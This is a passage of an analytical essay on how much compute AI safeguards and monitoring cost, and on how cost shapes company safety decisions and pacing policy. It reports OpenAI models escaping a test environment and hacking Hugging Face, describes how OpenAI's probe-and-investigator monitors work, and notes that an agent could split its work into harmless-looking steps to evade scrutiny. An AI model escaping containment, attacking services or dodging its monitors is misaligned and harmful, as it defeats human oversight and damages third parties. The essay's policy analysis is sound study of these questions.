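An ordinary classifier learns a policy indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples, and someone has to retrain it when the policy changes. Safety Reasoner instead takes the policy as input with every item it checks, so OpenAI can change the rules in less time than retraining would take. This reduces training but adds compute to every check, which probably takes more compute overall on a service with heavy traffic. OpenAI says the flexibility sometimes more than justifies the extra compute.

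The 16% is a share of a total that already includes the safety reasoning. If 16 units of compute out of 100 go to safety, the other 84 run the product, and the overhead is $16/84 \approx 19\%$. OpenAI doesn't define "total compute" further. It might mean all the inference for the new product or include other work around the launch.

The figure is also a maximum, not an average. OpenAI often launches products with stricter policies and relatively large amounts of safety compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks in practice. The share presumably falls later for at least some products. It may be highest for images and video, since Safety Reasoner checks these step by step while the model generates them.

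OpenAI also uses a cascade to limit compute. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first select content on the subject, and Safety Reasoner examines only that content. Anthropic's first stage detects signs of an attack, but OpenAI's detects a topic, so it will escalate many innocent biology questions. The second stage will therefore use more compute on a service that many biologists use.

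Safety Reasoner sometimes runs alongside the product, like the parallel checks in OpenAI's developer tools. This shortens the user's wait but saves no compute.

### The August 2026 pause and the 20% figure

OpenAI's larger figure concerns the behaviour of its own models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework.

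OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that right after the July incident, the company stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored that work in stages as it isolated each workload more strictly. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold when it published the post on 18 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs stayed paused.

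The same post introduced new monitoring. Probes read the model's activations at every token it generates and pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each using more compute than the last. The investigators check the model's actions, its reasoning where available, and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat the safeguards. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

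OpenAI estimates the monitoring overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" and adds that it varies substantially between workloads. This baseline excludes inference that OpenAI doesn't monitor and the part of training that isn't inference. In reinforcement learning, a model first generates attempts at a task, which is inference, and the training program then updates its parameters. If generating attempts took 60% of a run's compute, monitoring them at the 20% rate would add 12% to the run.

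The 20% is relative to the compute used by the monitored work, not OpenAI's whole compute budget. If that work used a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring it would add 2% to the total. OpenAI doesn't publish what share the monitored work uses.

OpenAI's monitors and Anthropic's classifiers both start with probes, so the difference between 20% and 1% must come mostly from the later stages. Even a stage that rarely runs can matter, as some invented numbers show. If a reviewer uses half as much compute as the work it reads, and reads 30% of that work, it adds 15%. If an investigator uses five times as much compute as the work it examines, and examines 1% of the work, it adds another 5%. Checking whether an agent misbehaved over hundreds of steps is also harder than recognising a conversation about a nerve agent.

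A monitor could save some compute by ending a bad training run early. But to offset a 20% overhead, it would have to stop two in five runs halfway through, assuming all runs are the same size. OpenAI describes the monitoring only as overhead.

### What the pause cost

The 20% doesn't include the pause, which is an example of what Leike calls a time-to-deployment tax. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't give an amount.

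How much compute a pause wastes depends on what the chips do in the meantime. If 10,000 chips stand idle for two weeks, the company loses about 3.4 million chip-hours. If they run other useful experiments, it loses much less compute and the main effect is delay. OpenAI kept some work going, so its loss was probably in between. The training skipped during those two weeks doesn't count as saved compute, because the company meant to do it later.

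*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, and that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Anthropic's response doesn't show that its own monitoring uses less compute. A company might see no need to slow down because its safeguards are already in place, because its models are less dangerous, or because it judges the same risk differently.

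### Wider monitoring of Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all customer inference in which Astra uses tools, "with significant compute cost". It gives no percentage. The system parallels the internal one, but the internal system's 20% may be a poor guide to its overhead, because customers' tasks could trigger more or fewer investigations than OpenAI's own training runs and tests.

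Coverage inside the company also grew. In August, the requirement applied to reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. By late October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system now starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews flagged activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation, and a human response.

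Wider coverage raises the total compute that OpenAI uses for monitoring, but monitoring could stay the same or fall as a percentage of the compute being monitored. It would fall if the newly covered work were easier to check and led to fewer investigations. If a later figure were, say, 15%, monitoring could therefore still be using more compute in total than before.

### A serving test at Alibaba

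*PGuard* gives more detail than either company's announcements, but it reports a controlled test, not a deployed product. Alibaba's guard reads the main model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does, but some versions add a small network that keeps a running summary of the conversation. The Alibaba team ran three models on the same machines, alternating between runs with and without the guard over four rounds. Each round had 256 requests, eight at a time, with prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 512.

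One version of the guard, which updates its summary with a recurrent network, at first reduced output per second by 3.30–4.87%. A series of improvements lowered the loss to 1.16–1.75%. Most of the gain came from letting the main model continue while the server copied the risk scores off the chip. The guard's arithmetic stayed the same, so a FLOP count would not have shown the delay or its removal.

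Computing the scores only at selected tokens reduced the loss further, to 0.90–1.09%. The guard still updated its summary at every token, so the scores also reflected the text in between.

Differences this small are close to the noise. *PGuard* reports losses of 1.48–2.02% in another set of measurements of the same version, with the same prompt and answer lengths. In one test of a simpler version, the model was 0.88% faster with the guard, presumably by chance.

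Load matters more, because a busy chip has less idle time for the guard's work. When the chips were fully loaded, the recurrent version raised the cost per request by 3.6%, apparently on the smallest of the three models, where the loss at eight requests had been about 1%. The overhead at full load is probably the better guide for a large service, which tries to keep its chips busy.

These figures also exclude a second stage. If the guard escalates responses to a separate model, the extra compute depends on how many it flags. It flagged 0.215% of responses to the Alpaca instructions, and a second model cleared about three-quarters of the flagged responses. On real chatbot conversations it flagged about 5%, close to the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe escalated. In the full-load test, running a second large guard on everything raised compute to as much as 2.7 times that of the main model alone.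 At that rate, reviewing 0.215% of responses would add at most 0.4%, and reviewing 5% would add at most 8.5%, several times the overhead of the first stage.

### Why nobody can rank these percentages

The table shows why ranking the figures doesn't establish that Anthropic's safeguards are twenty times as efficient as OpenAI's.

| Safeguard | Published figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | The unguarded model's compute |
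| Anthropic's classifiers, 2026 | About 1% | Compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic |
| OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, 2025 | Up to 16% | Total compute, including the safety reasoning |
| OpenAI's monitoring, August 2026 | About 20% | The inference compute being monitored |
| PGuard, recurrent version | 1.16–1.75% | Output per second without the guard |

The 16% converts to an overhead of 19%, close to the 20% for monitoring. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the similarity is a coincidence, since the 19% comes from the highest value among several product launches and the 20% is a rough estimate for internal training and testing.

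The percentage of compute a safeguard adds also falls when the guarded model is bigger, as it did for constrained decoding. Anthropic tested its final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but reports the 1% figure for Claude Opus 4.0. If Sonnet uses less compute per request than Opus, as its lower price suggests, the same classifier would add more than 1% to Sonnet's compute.

The safeguards also do different jobs. Anthropic's classifiers screen for a narrow group of extremely dangerous subjects. Alibaba's guard sorts content into 29 categories, from everyday abuse to cyberattacks. OpenAI's monitors follow agents through long tasks and try to detect when they exceed their authority. A company could get a very low overhead by screening for only one rare harm, but that would not protect its customers from the others. A fair ranking would require testing each safeguard with the same model, traffic and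 harms, at the same false-alarm rate.

Even so, company figures include things that a laboratory can't easily measure, such as the share of real traffic that a cascade's first stage escalates, which largely determines how much compute the cascade uses. The figures also show how much overhead a company has accepted. OpenAI extended its monitoring after estimating the overhead at 20%, so it evidently didn't find that prohibitive. When a company measures several of its own systems on one scale, as Anthropic did, outsiders can follow the trend with some confidence even if they don't know the absolute amounts.

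The overheads that companies publish are weak evidence about a safeguard's net effect on compute. Outsiders can't check the measurements, and the companies choose which ones to publish. None shows how much compute a safeguard saved by stopping answers, or how much it added when users tried again. A company could find out by turning a safeguard on for a random half of its traffic and comparing the chip time per useful answer in each half. For a safeguard against weapons, that would leave the other half open to attackers. Anthropic or OpenAI could more reasonably compare two versions of the same safeguard, but that would show only which version uses less compute.

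## How cost claims shape the incentives of AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both run safeguards that add compute, so a measure doesn't have to save compute for a company to adopt it. But many people who write about AI safety expect cost to determine which measures companies keep as they compete. They disagree about what follows from that, and little public evidence shows how companies choose.

### Safety that companies want anyway

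Optimists argue that so much money is behind AI that companies will build more capable systems whatever safety researchers recommend, and that the safety methods most likely to spread are therefore those that also improve the product. In the best case, a method with a negative alignment tax would improve capabilities so much that every serious competitor would have to use it. Supporters usually cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was used to train InstructGPT and which the leading companies all adopted.

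In a related argument, such methods are called alignment windfalls, meaning investments that a company expects both to help align much more powerful AI and to raise its own profits within 3–12 months. Companies can only choose methods they know about, and startups tend to plan a month or two ahead and keep their discoveries secret. Someone who finds and publicises a windfall can therefore change what companies do without persuading them to care about safety.

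A safety measure can make a company money without saving compute. Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, splits research tasks into small steps that people can check. Running many small steps may well take more compute than asking one model for the answer, but Elicit's customers want accuracy and will pay for it.

Sceptics reply that a company can often adopt the profitable part of a method without the safe part. Suppose an agent thinks through the consequences of each action before taking it. It will probably make fewer mistakes, which makes it more capable. If it also considers whether the consequences are ethical, it takes slightly longer. The gain in capability justifies the time spent planning, but a company that wants only that gain can leave out the ethical check and save the extra time.

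The sceptics also doubt that finding safety methods that pay for themselves makes much difference. Companies will probably discover such methods without any concern for safety, and a safety researcher who gets there first may only bring the discovery forward by a few months. This seems right for obvious improvements, but it is less convincing for methods that take years of research, since companies that plan for the short term may never look for them.

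A bigger problem is that profitable methods may not cover the worst risks. A company that sells a chatbot has a commercial reason to stop it insulting people, but less reason to check whether it is hiding its intentions, because customers can't tell. Researchers who concentrate on profitable methods could neglect the measures that the market won't supply.

Even if safety methods save compute overall, a company can still have an incentive to skip some of them. Suppose a set of safety methods cuts a company's compute from 100 units to 70, and one more method, which prevents the worst outcomes, raises it to 90. The company still uses less compute than it would with no safety methods, but a competitor that skips the last method uses only 70 units.

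### How cheap is cheap enough?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says the leading companies agree that progress may soon have to slow, but none can slow down alone without losing ground to the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, although all would be better off if they cooperated. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing development.

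Suppose two AI companies can each add a safeguard that costs 5 units and prevents 3 units of expected damage to each company, because a disaster at one would hurt the whole industry. A company acting alone would spend 5 to avoid 3, so it does nothing. But if both act, each spends 5 and avoids 6. If engineers cut the cost to 2, each company will add the safeguard whatever the other does, even though it still uses more compute than it saves.

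A company has reason to adopt a safeguard when the overhead is smaller than the company's own benefit from it. That benefit is usually above zero, so a safeguard doesn't have to save compute to be adopted. Cutting a safeguard's overhead from 24% to 1%, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, could change more decisions than finding a filter that saves 0.04%. A cut from 24% to 15% might change none, because 15% could still exceed the benefit.

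Recent conduct suggests that companies will accept some large costs even if their competitors don't. According to the Chinese news report *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (InfoQ, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure that it met safety standards. OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August. Companies may be willing to delay by a few weeks but not by a year, so these decisions don't refute the prisoner's dilemma, though they do count against the simplest version of it.

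Another part of the same announcement is closer to what the dilemma predicts. Amodei proposed that regulators impose a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which companies couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself chose to try 14 days. A company might well start with a short trial for practical reasons, but it would also accept less delay when acting alone than when its competitors had to wait too.

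### Reserving expensive safeguards for risky actions

Most of an AI system's actions can't cause a catastrophe, so a company could save its most expensive safeguards for the few that might. For example, it could give those actions to more heavily vetted models or have several models check every step. People who argue that expensive safeguards put a company at a competitive disadvantage usually assume instead that the safeguards apply to everything the system does.

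If a company uses 100 times the usual compute on 0.1% of its agents' actions, and all actions would otherwise use the same amount, its total compute is $0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 100 = 1.099$ times the usual total. This is only 9.9% more, which a company could plausibly accept.

This assumes that the company knows which 0.1% to pick. In practice some kind of classifier has to find them. Let $p$ be the share of actions that are dangerous, $h$ the share of those that the classifier catches, $f$ its false-alarm rate on the rest, and $m$ the multiple of the usual compute that a flagged action receives. Leaving out the classifier's own compute,

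$$\text{overhead} = \big(ph + (1-p)f\big)(m-1).$$

The table uses $p = 0.1\%$, $h = 90\%$ and $m = 100$.

| False-alarm rate | Actions flagged | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 19% |
| 1% | 1.09% | 108% |
| 5% | 5.09% | 503% |

A 1% false-alarm rate would be respectable for many classifiers, but here it more than doubles the compute used. In every row, the classifier also misses one in ten dangerous actions, which then get the ordinary treatment.

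The probe in Anthropic's classifier system flags 5.5% of traffic, slightly more than the last row. This is practical because the second stage uses much less compute than the main model, not 100 times more. Figures for Anthropic's own agents support the argument better. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic's monitoring marks between one and two in every thousand agent activities for further review. Spending 100 times the usual compute on those would add roughly 10–20% to total compute. But this review seems to happen after the agent has acted, so it can't replace a precaution that must come before the action. A separate system checks actions before they run, and in August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions.

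The total also depends on how much compute each risky action uses. If 0.1% of actions are risky and each uses ten times as much compute as an average action, together they use about 1% of compute. Using 100 times as much compute on them would then roughly double the total, even with a perfect classifier.

A company can make risky actions easier to find by restricting who can take them. Firms usually let only a few trusted employees move money out of the company's bank account, and everyone else sends them requests. An AI company could likewise let only vetted agents change training code or copy a model's parameters. It would then need to check permissions instead of guessing which actions are dangerous. This works less well when harm builds up from many ordinary-looking steps, and an agent that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a reason to split its work into such steps.

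### When compute gets cheaper

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, uses a mathematical model to show that cheaper compute can make AI less safe, even though it makes every safeguard more affordable. In the model, several actors compete to develop a dangerous technology. Each divides its spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well it competes. Safety may also cost more as performance rises, at a rate set by a parameter $\theta$, because a more advanced system could be harder to make safe.

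When the actors are identical, a lower compute price increases safety if and only if safety has higher returns to scale than performance. That is, safety must grow faster than performance when an actor raises spending on both by the same proportion.

Suppose a company buys 80 units of compute for performance and 20 for safety. The price halves, so the same budget buys 160 and 40. If the more capable system needs 30 units of safety work to be as safe as the old one, the company now has more than enough. If it needs 60, the company's AI has become more dangerous, although spending on safety hasn't changed and the amount of safety work has doubled. The company could move 20 units across from performance, but competitors who didn't would pull ahead. In this second case, more expensive compute would have been better for safety. (The numbers are invented. The model itself lets the actors rebalance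 their spending.)

For the same reason, some caution seems warranted about safety measures that save compute. If an efficient classifier frees 20 units of compute and the company spends them on training a more capable model, that training offsets part, and possibly all, of the safety benefit.

The results on competition also suggest that subsidising compute can make AI less safe. Safety tends to be highest when one actor is so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. It is lower when the actors are evenly matched, and can be especially low when one has a small lead, because those behind may give up safety to catch up. An enormous subsidy to a single actor can therefore make the outcome as safe as desired, but a modest one may make it less safe. A modest subsidy generally does more good when given to the leader than to a laggard, though this depends on some of the assumptions.

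Subsidising the actor that cares most about safety can backfire too, since its rivals may take more risks to keep up. Such a subsidy is typically the right choice if the rival sees almost no risk of disaster, but it is unclear whether to offer one when the two actors' beliefs about that risk are closer. Jensen and colleagues conclude that changing prices alone isn't an especially promising policy and that conditional subsidies, such as a discount for companies that pass a safety audit, are probably much better.

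A legal limit on risk would change the incentive more directly. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes such a regime, based on risk assessments. Companies would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, and so need ten times the compute, because using them would lower each company's assessed risk. The group concedes that risk assessment is subjective, which makes the regime vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

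### Whose compute pays for safety

Extra compute for safety research has to come from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, a regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe, within limits on how much service customers may lose and how long any capability may be delayed.

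Taking compute from capability research has the extra benefit of giving safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. But it also keeps the company at each level of danger for longer, and customers wait longer for the better services that the finished technology would bring. If those services are valuable enough, taking the compute from customers is the better choice. If their value is below a certain level, some of the compute should come from capability research too.

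In Gan's baseline, customer-funded safety work, most of it done early, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both starting probabilities are assumptions, so the results illustrate how the model behaves and aren't forecasts.

Gan also asks whether a company should commit to a fixed safety share before anyone knows which safety methods will work. Among the rules tested, committing early has little downside unless the safety work also advances capability. This complicates the negative-tax argument, which favours methods that improve both safety and capability.

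### Anthropic's 6%

Hardly any public figures show how companies divide their compute. In September 2026 Anthropic published some of its own in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that from 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and AI-driven research and development took about 12%.

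The 6% is a share of research compute, which excludes the compute used to serve customers. The safety portion presumably also excludes the classifiers that screen customers' requests. If research took half of Anthropic's compute, safety research would be 3% of the total. The figure also covers only one week, and the share could change a good deal when a large training run starts or ends.

IT之家 also reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training the most advanced models, so the share doesn't measure the company's overall effort. A hundred people studying small models could use less compute than one training run. Spending on safety research may still be large. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10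 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and the July share held all quarter, safety research cost about $300 million.

Counting publications is another measure, and it doesn't depend on how much compute a project needs. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to judge from the titles which of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers were about safety. But companies choose what to publish, and a title doesn't show how much work a project took.

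Safety research might receive a low share of compute because it needs little, in which case Anthropic's 6% is plenty, or because other work gets priority for chips. Anthropic's figure doesn't show which explanation is right, and a higher figure wouldn't either.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this effort over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its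 requests for chips.

OpenAI could also have kept its promise while giving the team a small and shrinking share of its compute, because "secured to date" referred to a fixed amount and the company's total kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. If compute grew at that rate, a fifth of one year's compute in 2023 would be 7% of a year's compute in 2024 and 2% in 2025. Spread over four years, it would be an even smaller share.

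This is the clearest public case of a company saying in advance how much compute safety should get and then, by these accounts, providing less. It suggests that the main drawback of safety research for the company was that it used chips that could do other work. OpenAI may also have refused the requests for other reasons, such as doubts about particular projects.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes a new pledge, under which companies would give 25% of their compute to safety once their models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure is based on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20–30% of a plant's capital costs. Unlike OpenAI's pledge, this one would have a trigger that outsiders could see, but they would still need a way to check that companies gave the full 25%.

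### Publishing where the compute goes

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the reports. Lifland considers this necessary for enforcing nearly any limit on AI research other than switching off the chips, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

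A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a procedure.

1. The company logs every job it runs, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For inference it also logs the model and the number of tokens.
2. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company converts different chips to a common unit and estimates how much compute sat idle.
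3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and descriptions of some randomly chosen projects.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The company would then move compute away from capabilities work. The table shows their example allocations. They are illustrations, not measurements of any company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
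|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Of the 46 percentage points that leave capabilities research, 32 go to customers. A company would lose research speed but could sell much more of its product, which makes the plan easier to accept than one that leaves chips idle. In their announcement of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the very rapid progress they expect when AI takes over AI research) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and should be used to set up more durable rules.

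IFP, a think tank, proposes setting risk thresholds for automated AI research and encouraging companies to shift resources to customers or safety only after they cross a threshold.

### Passing off capabilities work as safety

A company under a cap would have a strong reason to label its research as safety research, and much of it could honestly be labeled either way. For example, training a model to follow a safety policy more closely may also make it better at following instructions in general.

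Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This closes a loophole, but it also means that a method with a negative alignment tax would count against a company's capabilities allowance. The rule would therefore favour safety methods that don't improve the product. That could complement the market, since companies already have a commercial incentive to develop the methods that do.

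Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the definition hardest to game would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They reject it partly because companies should be able to use their remaining compute for safety. Their own definition exempts narrowly defined safety work and product development, and leaves out jobs that use very little compute. They would rather wrongly count harmless work than wrongly exempt work that speeds up AI.

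Random checks would catch large-scale relabelling. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe, say, 30 projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. If a tenth of the exempt compute were really capabilities work, a single disclosure would have a 96% chance ($1 - 0.9^{30}$) of including at least one such project. If the share were 2%, the chance would be 45%. Somebody would still have to recognise from the description that the project was capabilities work. A company could also avoid the log by using someone else's chips, which Dean and Larsen list among the attacks that worry them most.

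They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown but argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be larger than the 4% used for safety and similar research in their "before" example. The audit might be accurate enough to enforce a cap on capabilities work but not to show whether a company had doubled its safety research.

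Judging companies by the share of compute they spend on safety also penalises efficiency. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute to serve customers and 23.7 for classifiers, then cuts the classifiers to 1 unit without weakening them. Their share falls from 19% to 1%, and a reader of the disclosure might conclude that the company had given up on safety. A company that wanted to look responsible could keep the old classifiers, or run every check twice, to keep its share high.

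Waiting periods still require definitions. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only research meant to improve future models' capabilities, so someone has to decide which research that is. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as such delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

### Has a cost claim ever changed a decision?

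Showing that a safeguard's cost changed a company's decision would require a record of what the company planned before it learned the cost and what it did afterwards. The most convincing case would be a company that rejected a safeguard and then adopted it when its cost fell, with nothing else changing. Budgets, minutes or testimony from the people who decided could provide this evidence.

Anthropic's classifiers are the closest example of lower compute leading a company to deploy a safety measure, since compute was one reason Anthropic didn't deploy its prototype. But Anthropic also reduced false refusals before it deployed a later version, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the lower compute would have been enough by itself.

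In other cases, such as OpenAI's wider monitoring and Anthropic's training delay, companies went ahead despite a drawback they knew about. By contrast, the Superalignment team's experience suggests that safety work can go short of compute when chips are scarce. None of these decisions depended on a safety measure saving compute, and no company seems to have published an example of a decision that did.

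That silence is weak evidence, because a company that adopted a safeguard to save compute would have little reason to describe it as a safety decision. Its engineers might just record a faster filter or a smaller model. Regular, audited disclosures could help if they also included the share of traffic each safeguard covers. Researchers could then see whether coverage rises after a version that uses less compute appears, and whether it rises most at the companies with the fewest spare chips.
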